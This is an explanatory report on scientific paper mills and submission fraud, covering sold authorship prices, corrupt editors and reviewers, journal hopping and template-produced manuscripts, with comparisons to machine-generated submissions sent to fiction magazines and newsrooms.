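# What scientific paper mills reveal about industrialized AI submission fraud

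## What paper mills are and how submission works

A paper mill is a business that produces research manuscripts in bulk and sells researchers either the manuscripts or places on their author lists. Its customers need publications for a degree, a job or a promotion, and buying a paper is quicker than doing the research. In *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles*, Cheng, Yang and Allen (2026) used the database of Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn research, to count 10,409 mill papers that journals had withdrawn by 2024. Editors outside science now face a related problem, as people use language models (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to generate stories for fiction magazines and article proposals for newsrooms, then submit them as their own work.

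In January 2024 Vijayalakshmi S, an economics researcher at RV University in Bengaluru, India, sent a study to the journal *Discover Energy*, which rejected it and suggested revisions. She later presented the work at a conference. That April somebody else submitted it to the *Journal of Infrastructure, Policy and Development*, which published it in September under the names of researchers in Oman, India and Saudi Arabia. According to Retraction Watch's *Study is stolen, sold, published. Now the victim is accused of plagiarism* (2026), she learned of this only when another journal rejected her own version as too similar to the published one.

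She complained on LinkedIn. Ashutosh Tiwari, who runs a counselling firm and had once paid a publishing service himself, then searched the messaging app Telegram for keywords from the paper and found a matching advertisement. It offered first authorship for 15,000 rupees (about $165), second authorship for 10,000 and each remaining place for 5,000. The listed first author denies buying a place or dealing with any mill, and says a mutual contact introduced him to his co-authors, none of whom he knows. Somebody writing on behalf of one researcher involved apologised to Vijayalakshmi and offered her a different study to publish under her own name. The journal, by then under new owners, eventually took the paper off its website. Retraction Watch reported that it published no retraction notice and gave no reason, although guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises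 editors and publishers, call for both.

Nobody made this study up. The data and the argument were Vijayalakshmi's, and the fraud lay in the list of authors.

### A trade without an agreed definition

Mills often work with brokers, go-betweens that promise clients publication in particular journals for a fee. Tiwari had bought something close to a broker's service. He had written his own paper and paid 10,000 rupees in the hope of getting it quickly into a journal that would count towards his doctorate. Submission fraud is a wider offence that doesn't require a business. It means sending work to a venue while deceiving the editors about who made it, how they made it, or whether its contents are real. A venue is any outlet that accepts outside work, such as a journal, conference, fiction magazine or news publication.

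Researchers do not agree on what a paper mill is, as Richardson (2025) noted in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* while presenting one of the largest studies of the trade. That study, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025), describes mills as sellers of mass-produced, low-quality and fabricated research. COPE (2024) describes them as commercial agencies that help authors create "fake or manipulated data and articles". Neither definition fits the seller of Vijayalakshmi's study well, because the study was genuine. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that includes any commercial entity selling undeclared services for research manuscripts. This covers her case, but it also covers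 a ghostwriter with a single client.

Accounts also differ on how much of the chain belongs to the mill. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) report in *BuyTheBy* that people usually think of mills as selling authorship of ready-made manuscripts and colluding with editors to get them published. They prefer to treat mills as one part of a larger market in academic fraud, alongside sellers of degrees, essays and patents. Their data give this view some support. One Indian business they followed advertised thirteen kinds of product, including places as inventor on a patent, editorships of textbooks and a "national" award.

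The unclear boundary of what counts as a paper mill affects the numbers. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting others write theirs, or writing for others. The survey figure doesn't show how many had dealt with a mill. Cheng and colleagues counted about ten thousand retracted mill papers, while *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected ones over twenty years. Slow retraction explains part of the gap, and the criteria for suspicion explain an unknown part of the rest. In *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues (2024) list topics that still need basic research, including how mills operate, who works for them and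 who buys from them.

### What editors check and what they trust

Any researcher can submit a manuscript to a scientific journal. An editor, often a working scientist who does the job on the side, rejects the plainly unsuitable ones and sends the rest out for peer review, in which researchers from the same field advise on whether to publish them. These reviewers, who are volunteers, ask whether the method suits the question and whether the results support the conclusion. They typically assume that the research is real and do not look for fraud, according to *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, an investigation in The Conversation by a journalist and two computer scientists. Reviewers rarely see laboratory notebooks or raw data.

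Jillian Goldfarb, who edited the journal *Fuel* until 2023, had software for catching plagiarism, duplicate submissions and suspicious changes of author, but found it insufficient when she was assessing more than 50 papers a day. It is harder still to establish whether the listed authors did the work. Ursić, Campbell and Rudan (2026), in *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes*, explain that when authors ask to add a colleague after submission, the editor has to presume innocence and proving misconduct takes time, so the easy course is to allow the change. They say that editors reject most mill manuscripts, and that some of the others get through because a review was shallow, without bad faith by anyone at the journal.

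Many journals also publish special issues outside their regular schedule, often run by a guest editor. A corrupt or careless guest editor can let in a whole batch of mill papers. The journalist Jonathan Moens reported on one alleged scheme aimed at special issues, and the publisher Taylor & Francis rejected about 300 dubious proposals for such issues in 2023.

A journal's standing depends heavily on indexing, or inclusion in a selective database such as Web of Science or Scopus. Employers treat indexing as a sign of quality. In Egypt, a candidate for full professor needs at least five publications in two years. Papers in indexed journals earn extra points and face no further scrutiny, so the committee in effect relies on the journal's checks. Sellers respond to this demand, and nearly two thirds of the 18,710 advertisements that Richardson and colleagues collected mention Scopus.

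Two sanctions apply after publication. Retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. COPE's definition, quoted by the publisher MDPI in *Amending the Scientific Record*, covers articles with flaws so serious that readers cannot rely on the findings. Delisting removes an entire journal from an index, after which its papers count for less in researchers' careers. Scopus stopped covering the *Journal of Infrastructure, Policy and Development* in January 2025, four months after the journal published the stolen study.

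Fiction magazines commonly find new work through open calls, which invite the public to send finished stories. The editor or a few assistant readers go through the submissions and judge little besides the story itself, which contains no data to test and describes events that are supposed to be invented. The editor trusts that the sender wrote the story and has not already sold it elsewhere, and usually has the writer promise this in the contract.

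A freelance journalist, by contrast, usually sends a newsroom a short proposal, or pitch, before writing the article. The editor weighs the idea, perhaps looks up the writer's earlier work, and commissions the piece. Checking after that varies widely. Some magazines employ people to call everyone an article quotes, while at many websites a single editor reads the copy and follows the links. Without those calls, the editor is trusting that the interviews took place and that the writer exists under something like the name on the pitch.

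### Who pays whom

Subscription journals charge libraries and readers. Open-access journals are free to read, and a fast-growing number of them charge authors a fee, called an article processing charge, though some charge nobody. A mill's customer may therefore pay for a place on the paper and also help cover the journal's fee. The median advertised price of first authorship in *BuyTheBy* is $788. The return comes later, as a promotion or, in some countries, a cash bonus for publishing.

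Publishers say that the fee has no bearing on acceptance. But a journal that charges authors earns nothing when it rejects a paper, and Bodo Stern, a former editor of the journal *Cell*, told The Conversation that one should expect such journals to accept papers. Would-be middlemen also see the fees as an incentive. An Egyptian journal editor offered to send manuscripts to a Brazilian medical school's journals in return for 30% of the publication fees, apparently unaware that the school charges none.

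Fiction magazines and newsrooms pay writers by the word or by the piece, though some literary magazines charge a small reading fee. A magazine that pays ten cents a word loses $400 if it accepts a 4,000-word story that the sender generated in a minute. There is little market for places on the byline, since publishing a short story doesn't earn anyone a professorship. The person committing the fraud wants the publication's payment, or sometimes the exposure. Editors' incentives differ too, because a fee-charging journal earns money when it accepts a bad paper and may face embarrassment years later, whereas a magazine loses money straight away.

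### From essay mills to ChatGPT

The name "paper mill" dates from the 1970s, when it meant companies that sold essays and theses to students. Nobody knows when mills selling research papers began to operate at scale. The earliest paper retracted over suspected mill involvement came out in 2004.

Paper mills drew wider attention in 2013, when the journal *Science* published an investigation into the sale of papers in China. According to the Brazilian magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*, an agency offered one of the reporters joint first authorship of a cancer paper for $14,800. The paper appeared some weeks later with two principal authors, one of whom had no record of research. In 2017 the cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne and the computer scientist Cyril Labbé described strikingly similar papers, each reporting the effects of suppressing a single gene in cancer cells. The same year the journal *Tumor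 Biology* retracted 106 articles over manipulated peer review, nearly all about single genes or small groups of genes.

Publishers were slow to notice paper mills. In 2019, Taylor & Francis editors escalated 175 ethics cases to the publisher's integrity team, and none concerned a mill. The publisher began looking for mills properly after Elisabeth Bik and three pseudonymous colleagues exposed a Chinese mill in 2020 that had 76 papers in one Taylor & Francis journal. By 2023 the team had almost 4,000 cases, about half involving mills. Meanwhile, Wiley retracted more than 11,300 papers from its Hindawi division.

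OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ursić and colleagues argue that until then, the labour of producing even a bad paper had limited paper mills, and that language models and large public datasets removed much of that limit. Machine-generated stories also flooded the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

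Mills were producing papers at industrial scale before chatbots could help them. Cheng and colleagues found a large spike in retracted mill papers in 2023, but it came too early to be attributed to chatbots, because journals retract papers long after publishing them. Among 204 retracted cancer papers that Byrne and colleagues examined in 2022, the median year of publication was 2019 and the median year of retraction was 2021. Hindawi's mass retractions also account for much of the 2023 spike.

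### Fabrication, mass production, false authorship and language help

Arguments about submission fraud go wrong when people confuse these four things. They can occur in the same paper, but evidence of one is not evidence of another, and editors have reason to treat them differently.

Fabricated work reports things that never happened. Steven Zielske, a cancer researcher in Detroit, noticed that a 2018 paper on prostate cancer showed identical graphs for two different cell lines, and the journal withdrew it for falsified material or data. Scientists can also fabricate data without a mill. In a 2002 survey of scientists with US government health funding, 0.5% of early-career respondents admitted to falsifying data in the previous three years. The equivalent in journalism is an invented interview, while fiction has no equivalent.

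Some mass-produced research is real but close to worthless. It usually takes a public dataset, picks one variable and one disease, and reports any link between them. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* examines papers of this kind that use NHANES, a large US health survey. A simple search for papers mentioning the survey returned 4,926 for 2023 and 7,876 for 2024. The study does not attribute the formulaic papers to mills, and many of the associations they report stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Researchers who write such papers under their own names deceive nobody, but it is submission fraud when a mill writes the paper and somebody else signs it.

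Sold authorship and false identities are lies about who the author is. Vijayalakshmi's study falls into this category, as does gift authorship, the old habit of adding a senior colleague who contributed nothing. Ursić and colleagues point out that gift authorship was common long before mills and usually involves no payment. Whether an assumed name is an offence depends on convention. Fiction editors routinely publish stories under pen names, but a freelance reporter who invents a name and biography takes away the editor's main means of judging whether to believe the article.

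Many honest authors use AI for language help, especially those writing in a second language. Whether this is acceptable depends on the venue's rules and on disclosure. Science Chronicle (2025) reported that a journal retracted a group of commentaries because they showed strong signs of machine-generated text that the authors had not declared. One author replied that he had used ChatGPT mostly to edit and refine the language, and conceded that he had not disclosed it. If that is true, he received the same sanction as a mill's customer for a much smaller fault. The current rules allow this. COPE rewrote its retraction guidelines in 2025, and its chair said in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that the main reason was problems such as mills. According to Library Learning Space (2025), the guidelines now treat both undisclosed AI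 use and mill fraud as misrepresentation that warrants retraction. Some fiction magazines go further and refuse any AI involvement, even when it is declared.

One journal did not retract a paper on drug delivery after readers pointed out that a figure was AI-generated nonsense, with a carrier molecule nearly the size of the lungs. The journal concluded that the research was legitimate and replaced the figure.

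## How paper mills sell authorship and obtain acceptance

### Why researchers buy

Researchers buy authorship mainly because a university, a hospital or a ministry counts their papers. Russia is one of the best-documented cases. In May 2012 President Putin decreed that Russian scholars should produce 2.44% of all papers in Web of Science journals by 2015, and that five Russian universities should enter the world's top 100 by 2020. The government picked 21 universities to climb the rankings, and universities wrote publication targets into contracts, promotion criteria and bonuses. Abalkina (2021) shows in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* that companies then appeared that sold places on papers bound for international journals. Dozens of businesses in Russia had already been selling dissertations for decades, and the volunteer network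 Dissernet found more than 10,000 theses with extensive plagiarism.

Mills adapt their products to different countries' rules. Chinese hospitals expect practising doctors to publish if they want promotion, and the known Chinese mills work mostly in medicine. Some Indian universities require publications for a doctorate. In the *BuyTheBy* data, Richardson and colleagues found sellers who named national journal lists as well as Scopus and Web of Science. Ninety-seven advertisements promised a journal in "Category B", a Ukrainian grade, and others cited Kazakhstan's KKSON list or an Indian list that has since closed. A Category B paper meets a Ukrainian requirement, though it probably does little for anybody's reputation abroad.

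Some buyers want something other than an academic post. *Authorship-for-Sale* (Dominy, 2026) mentions visa applications and entry to medical school. Most evidence on motives is similarly indirect, inferred from a rule and the market that grows up around it. Few researchers have asked the buyers themselves.

### What a place on a paper costs

*BuyTheBy* covers seven businesses from 2020 to 2026. They are based in India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The table gives their asking prices, in US dollars, for author positions on academic articles.

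| Author position | Places listed | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,206 | 788 | 57 | 5,631 |
| Second | 4,376 | 676 | 54 | 5,068 |
| Third | 4,397 | 570 | 48 | 4,505 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | 560 | 42 | 3,379 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | 420 | 36 | 1,800 |
| Sixth | 154 | 463 | 48 | 1,550 |

First authorship costs the most because evaluators usually give the first author the most credit. But prices vary much more within each row than between rows. Richardson and colleagues think this is mainly because sellers charge what their clients can afford. The Russian business alone listed 438 first-author places at more than $2,500, while an Indian buyer could get onto a conference paper for less than $100.

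The Russian mill that Abalkina studied, International Publisher, asked between €180 and €5,000 for a place on a paper's author list, depending on the position and the journal's standing. The most expensive place was first authorship of a paper that the company said would go to a special issue of a journal published by Frontiers Media. A 2013 investigation found prices in China from $1,600 to $26,300 for authorship in journals indexed in Web of Science.

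The Indian business in *BuyTheBy* cut its median price for first authorship of an "international" textbook from about $180 to about $84 in the second half of 2022. In the summer of 2024, it raised its price for conference papers twice within a month.

These are all asking prices, and some clients certainly pay less because sellers offer package deals. Still, one small test suggests the figures are realistic. Reporters at the Estonian broadcaster ERR invented a computer scientist and contacted seven sellers on WhatsApp. According to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026), five answered within half an hour, and the highest price offered was $800. That is almost exactly the median first-author price in the table.

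A mill makes more money by selling more places on the same manuscript, since it only has to produce the paper and get it published once. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) makes this point and cites the Russian mill, whose papers averaged 3.9 authors in a field where 2.6 was normal. Six places at the median prices above would bring in about $3,500. This is close to the average asking price in International Publisher's catalogue, which listed roughly 2,000 papers for a combined $6.5 million, or about $3,250 each. The company also limited its risk by selling some of the places before having a manuscript written.

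### How sellers find customers

International Publisher is a registered company with an office in a Moscow skyscraper. On its website, customers chose a paper's topic, their position in the author list, the journal's rank and the approximate publication date. The company disclosed the names of the journal and the other authors only after payment. It also sent mass emails and, by its own account, had contracts with universities and ran seminars for their staff on publishing abroad.

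The Insider, a Russian news site, documented a test purchase from the company in 2019. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Entrepreneurship Education* and reported a survey of students in the Siberian city of Omsk, but none of its authors lived or worked in the region or specialised in education. They included journalists, a chemist, a historian and an engineer, and some admitted that they had bought their places.

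Other sellers send offers to strangers. In August 2026, Richard Fateman, a Berkeley computer scientist who had retired 18 years earlier, received an offer of co-authorship in return for paying part of the publication costs. Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn't the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) reports that the sender called itself Springer Journals Online and has no connection with the well-known publisher Springer.

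Most of the trade that researchers can observe takes place in open groups on WhatsApp and Telegram. Yagmur Ozturk, who studies these groups, described them to Berroir (2026) in *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »*. Posts list paper titles, author positions and prices under headings such as "add your name to a research article". Ozturk conceded that the sellers' customer service was excellent, with discounts on public holidays, New Year greetings and replies at any hour.

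### Matching advertisements to conference papers

A seller can advertise papers that never appear, so advertisements alone do not show how much fraud reaches print. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tried to find out for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes the proceedings of many engineering and computing conferences. They collected more than 4,000 different offers from over 200 social media channels, searched IEEE proceedings for the advertised titles, partly with software, and had people assess the possible matches.

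The researchers expected to find about a hundred offers and perhaps fifty published papers. They found 2,062 papers in 366 conference proceedings, with more than 7,500 authors in 56 countries. In the worst conference, advertised papers made up 23.51% of the proceedings. The first version of the study, from April 2026, reported 1,720 papers in 286 proceedings, and some accounts still give those numbers. Papers most often had six authors, as one would expect if every extra name brings in another payment. Co-authors tended to come from unrelated institutions and often had never worked together.

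One case shows how an offer of authorship can be matched to a published paper. An exercise on the website papermills.tilda.ws reproduces an offer from 18 October 2023 to sell the sixth author position on a paper about pedestrian safety and self-driving cars for "6 k", presumably rupees, or about $70. The seller promised publication in IEEE conference proceedings. A paper with the identical title and six authors appeared at an IEEE conference in November 2023. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, especially with such an ordinary title, but together they are hard to explain unless the seller knew about the paper in advance.

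An advertisement that appeared after a paper was published would prove little, because sellers often copy the titles of published papers. Even a sound match between an advertisement and a paper doesn't show that every author paid. Some may have written the paper, accepted a place as a favour, or not known that the others bought theirs. A match is good enough evidence for a publisher to investigate the paper, but it doesn't prove that any particular person bought a place.

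Two other attempts to match offers to published papers found lower rates than the IEEE study, where the rate was nearly half. Abalkina traced 419 of 1,009 offers by International Publisher to published papers, about 42%. Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds* reports that *Nature* journalists examined more than 600 advertisements for around 400 articles and identified 53 published papers with the same titles, about 13%. All three true rates are probably higher, since mills sometimes change titles before publication to protect their clients, and papers often appear in a different venue from the one advertised.

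IEEE has published around 2.3 million conference papers since 2003, more than 100,000 a year, and the matched advertisements date from 2021 to 2025. The advertised papers are therefore well under 1% of IEEE's output. But nearly a quarter of one conference's proceedings were on sale, which suggests that the problem lies with particular conferences.

This is partly because of how the conferences are organised. Outside groups run many of them, with IEEE only as a sponsor that receives the finished papers and takes no direct part in submission or review. The proceedings still enter Scopus, and in computer science a conference paper can count as much as a journal article. A buyer can therefore get an indexed publication without the checks a good journal would apply.

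Of the matched papers, 93% had Indian co-authors, and 22% had a co-author from a single Indian university where doctoral students have to publish. Ozturk cautions that the team collected only offers in English, and that searching platforms popular in China, for example, would probably have produced somewhat different results.

*Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published* (Brainard, 2026) reports that IEEE had retracted 66 of the identified papers, about 3%, by August 2026. In November, Sputnik Arabic's *سحب 1417 ورقة بحثية علمية في يوم واحد* (2026) reported the withdrawal of 1,417 papers in one day and linked it to commercial operations at research conferences. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the figure needs better confirmation.

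Retraction records alone would not have revealed this market. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student in Tallinn, compiled nearly 15,000 computer science retraction records and found that fewer than 2% involved direct misconduct over authorship. The notices more often cite problems with peer review. In Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), he explains that publishers generally record only what they can prove, and that buyers and sellers deal in private conversations.

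### Editors who accept the papers

International Publisher guaranteed publication, which no seller can honestly do if the journal might reject the paper. Abalkina found several likely explanations. In 2019 the company sent most of its papers to journals with low standards, presumably including predatory ones, which charge authors fees and check little. It claimed to own some journals and to agree publication dates with editors, and some of its offers listed the journal's editor as a co-author. Editors elsewhere have reported cash offers, one of them $3,000 for each accepted paper. At the median prices above, that bribe would use up nearly all the income from a six-author paper, so only a mill that charged more for each authorship place could afford it.

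The fourth explanation is the most awkward for editors. The company said it approached established researchers who had written good papers. According to the company, each researcher kept one place on the author list, the company sold the other two or three, and the researcher, the journal and the company shared the money. If this is true, the research may be sound, and even careful review would not reveal the sale.

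Evidence about corrupt editors used to be anecdotal because most journals don't disclose who handled which paper. *PLOS ONE*, a very large open-access journal, names the editor of each article. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines the 18,329 editors who accepted the 276,956 articles the journal had published since 2006, 702 of which it had retracted.

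Every editor of a big journal will accept a few papers that the journal later retracts, so the team tested whether any editor had accepted more of them than chance would explain. They calculated how likely each editor's total was if every article the editor accepted had the same chance of retraction as the journal's average for that year. Because they tested thousands of editors, some would look suspicious by chance, so they set the threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged editors at 5%. The test flagged 22 editors. A second test used critical comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, instead of retractions, and flagged 33.

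The researchers also counted editors whose own submissions went unusually often to flagged colleagues. This brought the total, without double counting, to 45 people, or 0.25% of *PLOS ONE*'s editors. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of its retracted articles. By a rough calculation from these percentages, the journal retracted about 6% of the papers they accepted, compared with less than 0.2% of those accepted by other editors. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

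*PLOS ONE* is supposed to assign papers to editors at random, but it struggles to recruit editors and lets authors recommend one, so a determined author has a fair chance of getting a friend as editor. One group of editors, spread over four countries and active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has since retracted more than half of the papers these editors accepted, with almost identical notices citing "concerns about authorship, competing interests, and peer review".

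The 30.2% figure is slightly inflated, because the team chose these editors partly for their retractions. Retraction counts also depend on who gets investigated. If a publisher becomes suspicious of an editor and checks everything that editor accepted, it will retract papers that might have gone unnoticed had a colleague accepted them. Neither point explains why the editors kept choosing one another. But the data can't show whether money changed hands, and Richardson and colleagues say that some of the groups may be informal circles of academics doing favours, with no mill involved.

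The team found similar patterns at ten journals of Wiley's Hindawi division, where they flagged 53 editors for retracted papers, six of them at more than one journal. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, points out in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025) that the researchers used her journal partly because it publishes the data, and that the problem affects the whole industry. That seems right, since a journal that conceals its editors' names can't turn up in such a study.

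Conference organisers act as editors, so the team ran the same tests on IEEE conferences, treating each as one editor. They flagged 84 conferences for retracted papers and 183 for tortured phrases, the garbled synonyms that paraphrasing software leaves behind, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". At least seven conference series had too many of these phrases every year they ran, for at least three years. An IEEE spokesperson told Retraction Watch in 2025 that its checks caught almost all substandard submissions. Abalkina and colleagues found their 2,062 advertised papers the following year.

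### False reviewers and borrowed names

Even an honest editor can be deceived during peer review. Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers, because volunteers are hard to find. A mill can suggest a real scientist but supply an email address that the mill controls, then review its own paper. Springer gave this explanation for the mass retraction from *Tumor Biology* in 2017. In December 2021, the publisher SAGE retracted 122 papers over manipulated submission or review that it associated with mills.

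Some reviewers are real people but do not assess the manuscript. In a review mill, a group of reviewers produces generic reports that would fit almost any manuscript, often asking the author to cite the reviewers' own papers. M. Ángeles Oviedo García, a professor of marketing in Seville, finds review mills by reading the reviews that the publisher MDPI puts online. The University of Milan's *paper mills and review mills* warns that a request for citations does not by itself make a review fraudulent. Honest reviewers may also ask for them out of vanity. Review mills and paper mills do not need to conspire, because the reviewer wants a citation, the author wants approval, and neither gains from a careful reading.

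Special issues can let a mill supply the editor as well. According to Retraction Watch's *'Confusing and frankly, disturbing'*, two Hindawi special issues named a doctoral student at Hong Kong Polytechnic University as their lead editor. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop wrote to the university's president that the nearly 300 articles were "mostly meaningless gobbledegook" and suggested a paper mill. It later emerged that one of the student's former professors had stolen the student's identity.

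### ARDA and its list of journals

The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) is an Indian business that offers help with conferences, journal publication, and writing theses and articles. It acts as a broker and, unusually, its website lists the journals in which it guarantees publication. Richardson and colleagues used the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, to reconstruct how the list changed.

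ARDA offered 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 by March 2024. Over that period it listed 188 different journals, most of them covered by Scopus, Web of Science or both. Seventeen were probably hijacked, meaning that a mill had gained complete editorial control of a once-legitimate journal.

Of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA listed in 2020, Scopus later delisted 13, or a third, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it indexed that year. After Scopus delisted one group of journals in 2020 and 2021, ARDA removed all of them from its website in May 2021 and added new ones. Richardson and colleagues call this journal hopping, and it makes commercial sense because clients have little use for a paper in a delisted journal.

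Delisting hurts the journal, but the broker switches to another. There are many to choose from, since Scopus and Web of Science each delist around a hundred journals a year, while roughly ten times as many publish suspected mill papers.

Hardly anyone seems to have read the papers. The team downloaded more than 20,000 articles from five of ARDA's journals and found that between 34% and 98.7% of each journal's articles had nothing to do with its subject. A journal of HIV nursing published a study of roasting hazelnuts. Where the team could work out the authors' countries, more than half came from India, Iraq or Indonesia.

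ARDA's list is only ARDA's claim. A journal may be on it because its editor takes money from the broker, or because it accepts almost anything and the broker has noticed. The high rate of delisting fits both explanations. Either way, the large number of irrelevant articles shows that these five journals had no working editorial filter.

### The Pharmakon network

The Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network used a different route to publication. It looked like a research group, with its own name to put on papers, and it published mainly in established journals. Some accounts of the network wrongly describe a sum of US$117 million as the proceeds of fraud.

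In March 2022 an academic complained on Twitter that another journal had published a plagiarised version of their paper. *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) reports that the suspect paper's corresponding author used two nearly identical Hotmail addresses, and that the paper acknowledged a funder in Dhaka, Bangladesh, that did not appear in the standard registry of research organisations. A search for the funder's name turned up more papers. After excluding retraction notices and other unsuitable records, the researchers counted 120 publications in 56 journals from 12 publishers, with 312 authors affiliated with 232 organisations in 40 countries.

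McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the network was a fabrication. It advertised on Facebook for contributions to special issues and attracted mainly early-career researchers. One graduate student was an author of every paper, and his public profile also listed 343 peer reviews, an implausible number at that stage of a career. His university, the University of Hong Kong, responded promptly when the investigators contacted it, and he resigned from his programme later that year. Other researchers have cited the papers more than 7,000 times, but journals have formally retracted only three.

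In a separate step, McIntosh and colleagues looked up the 312 authors in Dimensions, a database of publications and grants, and added up the public research funding associated with them, which came to $117 million. Few of the authors held any grants, so a small number of people account for the total. The team looked at grants that began before 2019 as well as during and after the network's activity. A grant awarded before the network existed can't have been a reward for publishing with it, and a later one may have been awarded for the rest of the applicant's record. Grants also pay for staff and equipment, and several people often share one.

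Dominy nevertheless opens by saying that "fraudulent science pays" this amount, and writes that the 312 scientists pocketed millions in funding derived from the deception. The study shows only that people named as authors on these papers were also connected with $117 million of public money, which ought to interest the agencies that paid it. Nobody has worked out how much of it they would have received without the papers.

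It is also less certain than in the Telegram cases that anyone bought authorship. The suspicion rests on a co-authorship pattern seen in known authorship-for-sale schemes, with little senior mentorship and too many authors for the field. Some authors published steadily before, during and after the network's active years, while others published only during them. Those who published steadily may have believed the collaboration was real, and McIntosh and colleagues warn that timing alone cannot establish intent.

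### Buying as a public goods game

Richardson's general explanation of why people join in comes from experimental economics. In a public goods game, five players have $10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The pot then grows by half and is split equally among all five, whether or not they paid in. If everyone contributes $10, the $50 becomes $75 and each player gets $15 back, a $5 profit. If one player contributes nothing, the $40 becomes $60 and each gets $12. The four contributors then make $2 apiece, while the player who kept his money makes $12.

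Each player is tempted to keep their money whatever the others do. A dollar in the pot becomes $1.50, which is split five ways, so the person who contributed it gets back 30 cents. Contributing $10 therefore always costs that player $7. If all five reason like this, the pot is empty and nobody gains anything. In lab versions that run for many rounds, most people's contributions do shrink, though a core of players usually keeps contributing.

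For Richardson, the pot is what science gives everyone, including knowledge, careers and public funding. People contribute to it by doing honest research. Someone who publishes a bought paper draws on the pot without contributing, which economists call defection.

Punishment can make honesty worthwhile. In the example, a fine has to cost the defector more than $7 on average, so if the organiser catches only one in four defectors, the fine has to exceed $28. Richardson and colleagues expect journals to ever retract roughly that share of suspected mill papers. IEEE had retracted 3% of advertised papers by August, and at that rate the fine would have to exceed $200. In reality, retraction may come years after the promotion, and the employer may never hear of it.

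The game is less useful for explaining who buys authorship. Its logic applies equally to a physicist in Geneva and a doctoral student in Chennai, yet the advertised conference papers come overwhelmingly from a few places. Some of this concentration reflects where researchers have looked. But more than a fifth of the papers involve one university with a publication rule, and that rule explains the concentration better than a temptation all scientists share.

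The payments don't fit the game well either. In the game, everybody receives the same share, and a defector gains by keeping money back. A buyer pays several hundred dollars to look like a contributor, because employers divide the rewards by counting papers. Richardson concedes in a footnote that publication counts and similar measures record what somebody has taken out of the pot, not what they have put in. Treating publication counts this way makes the model fit the buyer better, but turns it into a model of people deceiving an employer with a forged credential. A hospital doctor who needs a paper for promotion, and has neither the time nor the training for research, may never have had a contribution to withhold.

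Some buyers may not realize they are taking part in fraud. Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges of Paper Mills and the Commercialization of Scientific Misconduct*, says that the reasons for buying remain poorly understood, and cites a 2023 case study of scholars whose papers were retracted after they had used mills as intermediaries. They believed that the journal had made an unfortunate mistake, though some may have claimed this to save face. International Publisher's contracts offered "publishing services" such as help with choosing a journal, and a client who brought a genuine manuscript could have believed that this was all they were buying. Someone who chose the third author position from a price list, on a paper they had never seen, is much less likely to have believed this.

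Richardson and colleagues admit that the word "defection" assumes honesty is the norm, and that for many junior doctors buying papers may now be the norm. Nearly half of the medical residents surveyed in southwest China admitted to some form of bought, sold or ghost-written paper, which supports that possibility. In a department where buying is the norm, the resident who does the research is the one taking a risk, because the work may fail and a colleague with a bought paper may get the post in the meantime.

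## How manuscripts are produced in bulk

A mill might earn about $3,500 from a six-author paper, which would pay for very little laboratory work. According to Byrne and colleagues, a genuine study of a single gene requires researchers to win funding, obtain ethical approval, buy reagents, get the experiments to work, repeat them and analyse the results, which can take years. A mill that invents its results skips nearly all of this. Its slowest step is probably peer review, which would explain why mills put effort into friendly editors and false reviewers.

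A paper mill starts with a topic, some data and the text of papers that journals have already accepted. Its writers replace terms in the old text and adjust the numbers and figures to match. The resulting manuscript might suit any of several journals, and the mill can add the author list after customers have paid.

### Swapping the gene and the cancer

The best-documented template is the study of one gene in one type of cancer. In a knockdown experiment, a scientist suppresses a gene in cultured cancer cells by adding a short RNA sequence that matches it. A second batch of cells receives a control sequence that matches no human gene. If only the first batch grows more slowly, the gene probably helps the cancer grow.

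Jennifer Byrne had helped discover a gene called TPD52L2, which only 19 papers mentioned in their titles or abstracts over 18 years. Five appeared within a single year and reported the effects of suppressing the gene in breast, stomach, liver, mouth and brain cancer cells. Byrne and Labbé compared these five in *Striking similarities between publications from China describing single gene knockdown experiments* (2016). The papers shared no authors, but their figures showed the same experiments in almost the same order, and all five concluded that the gene might one day matter for treatment.

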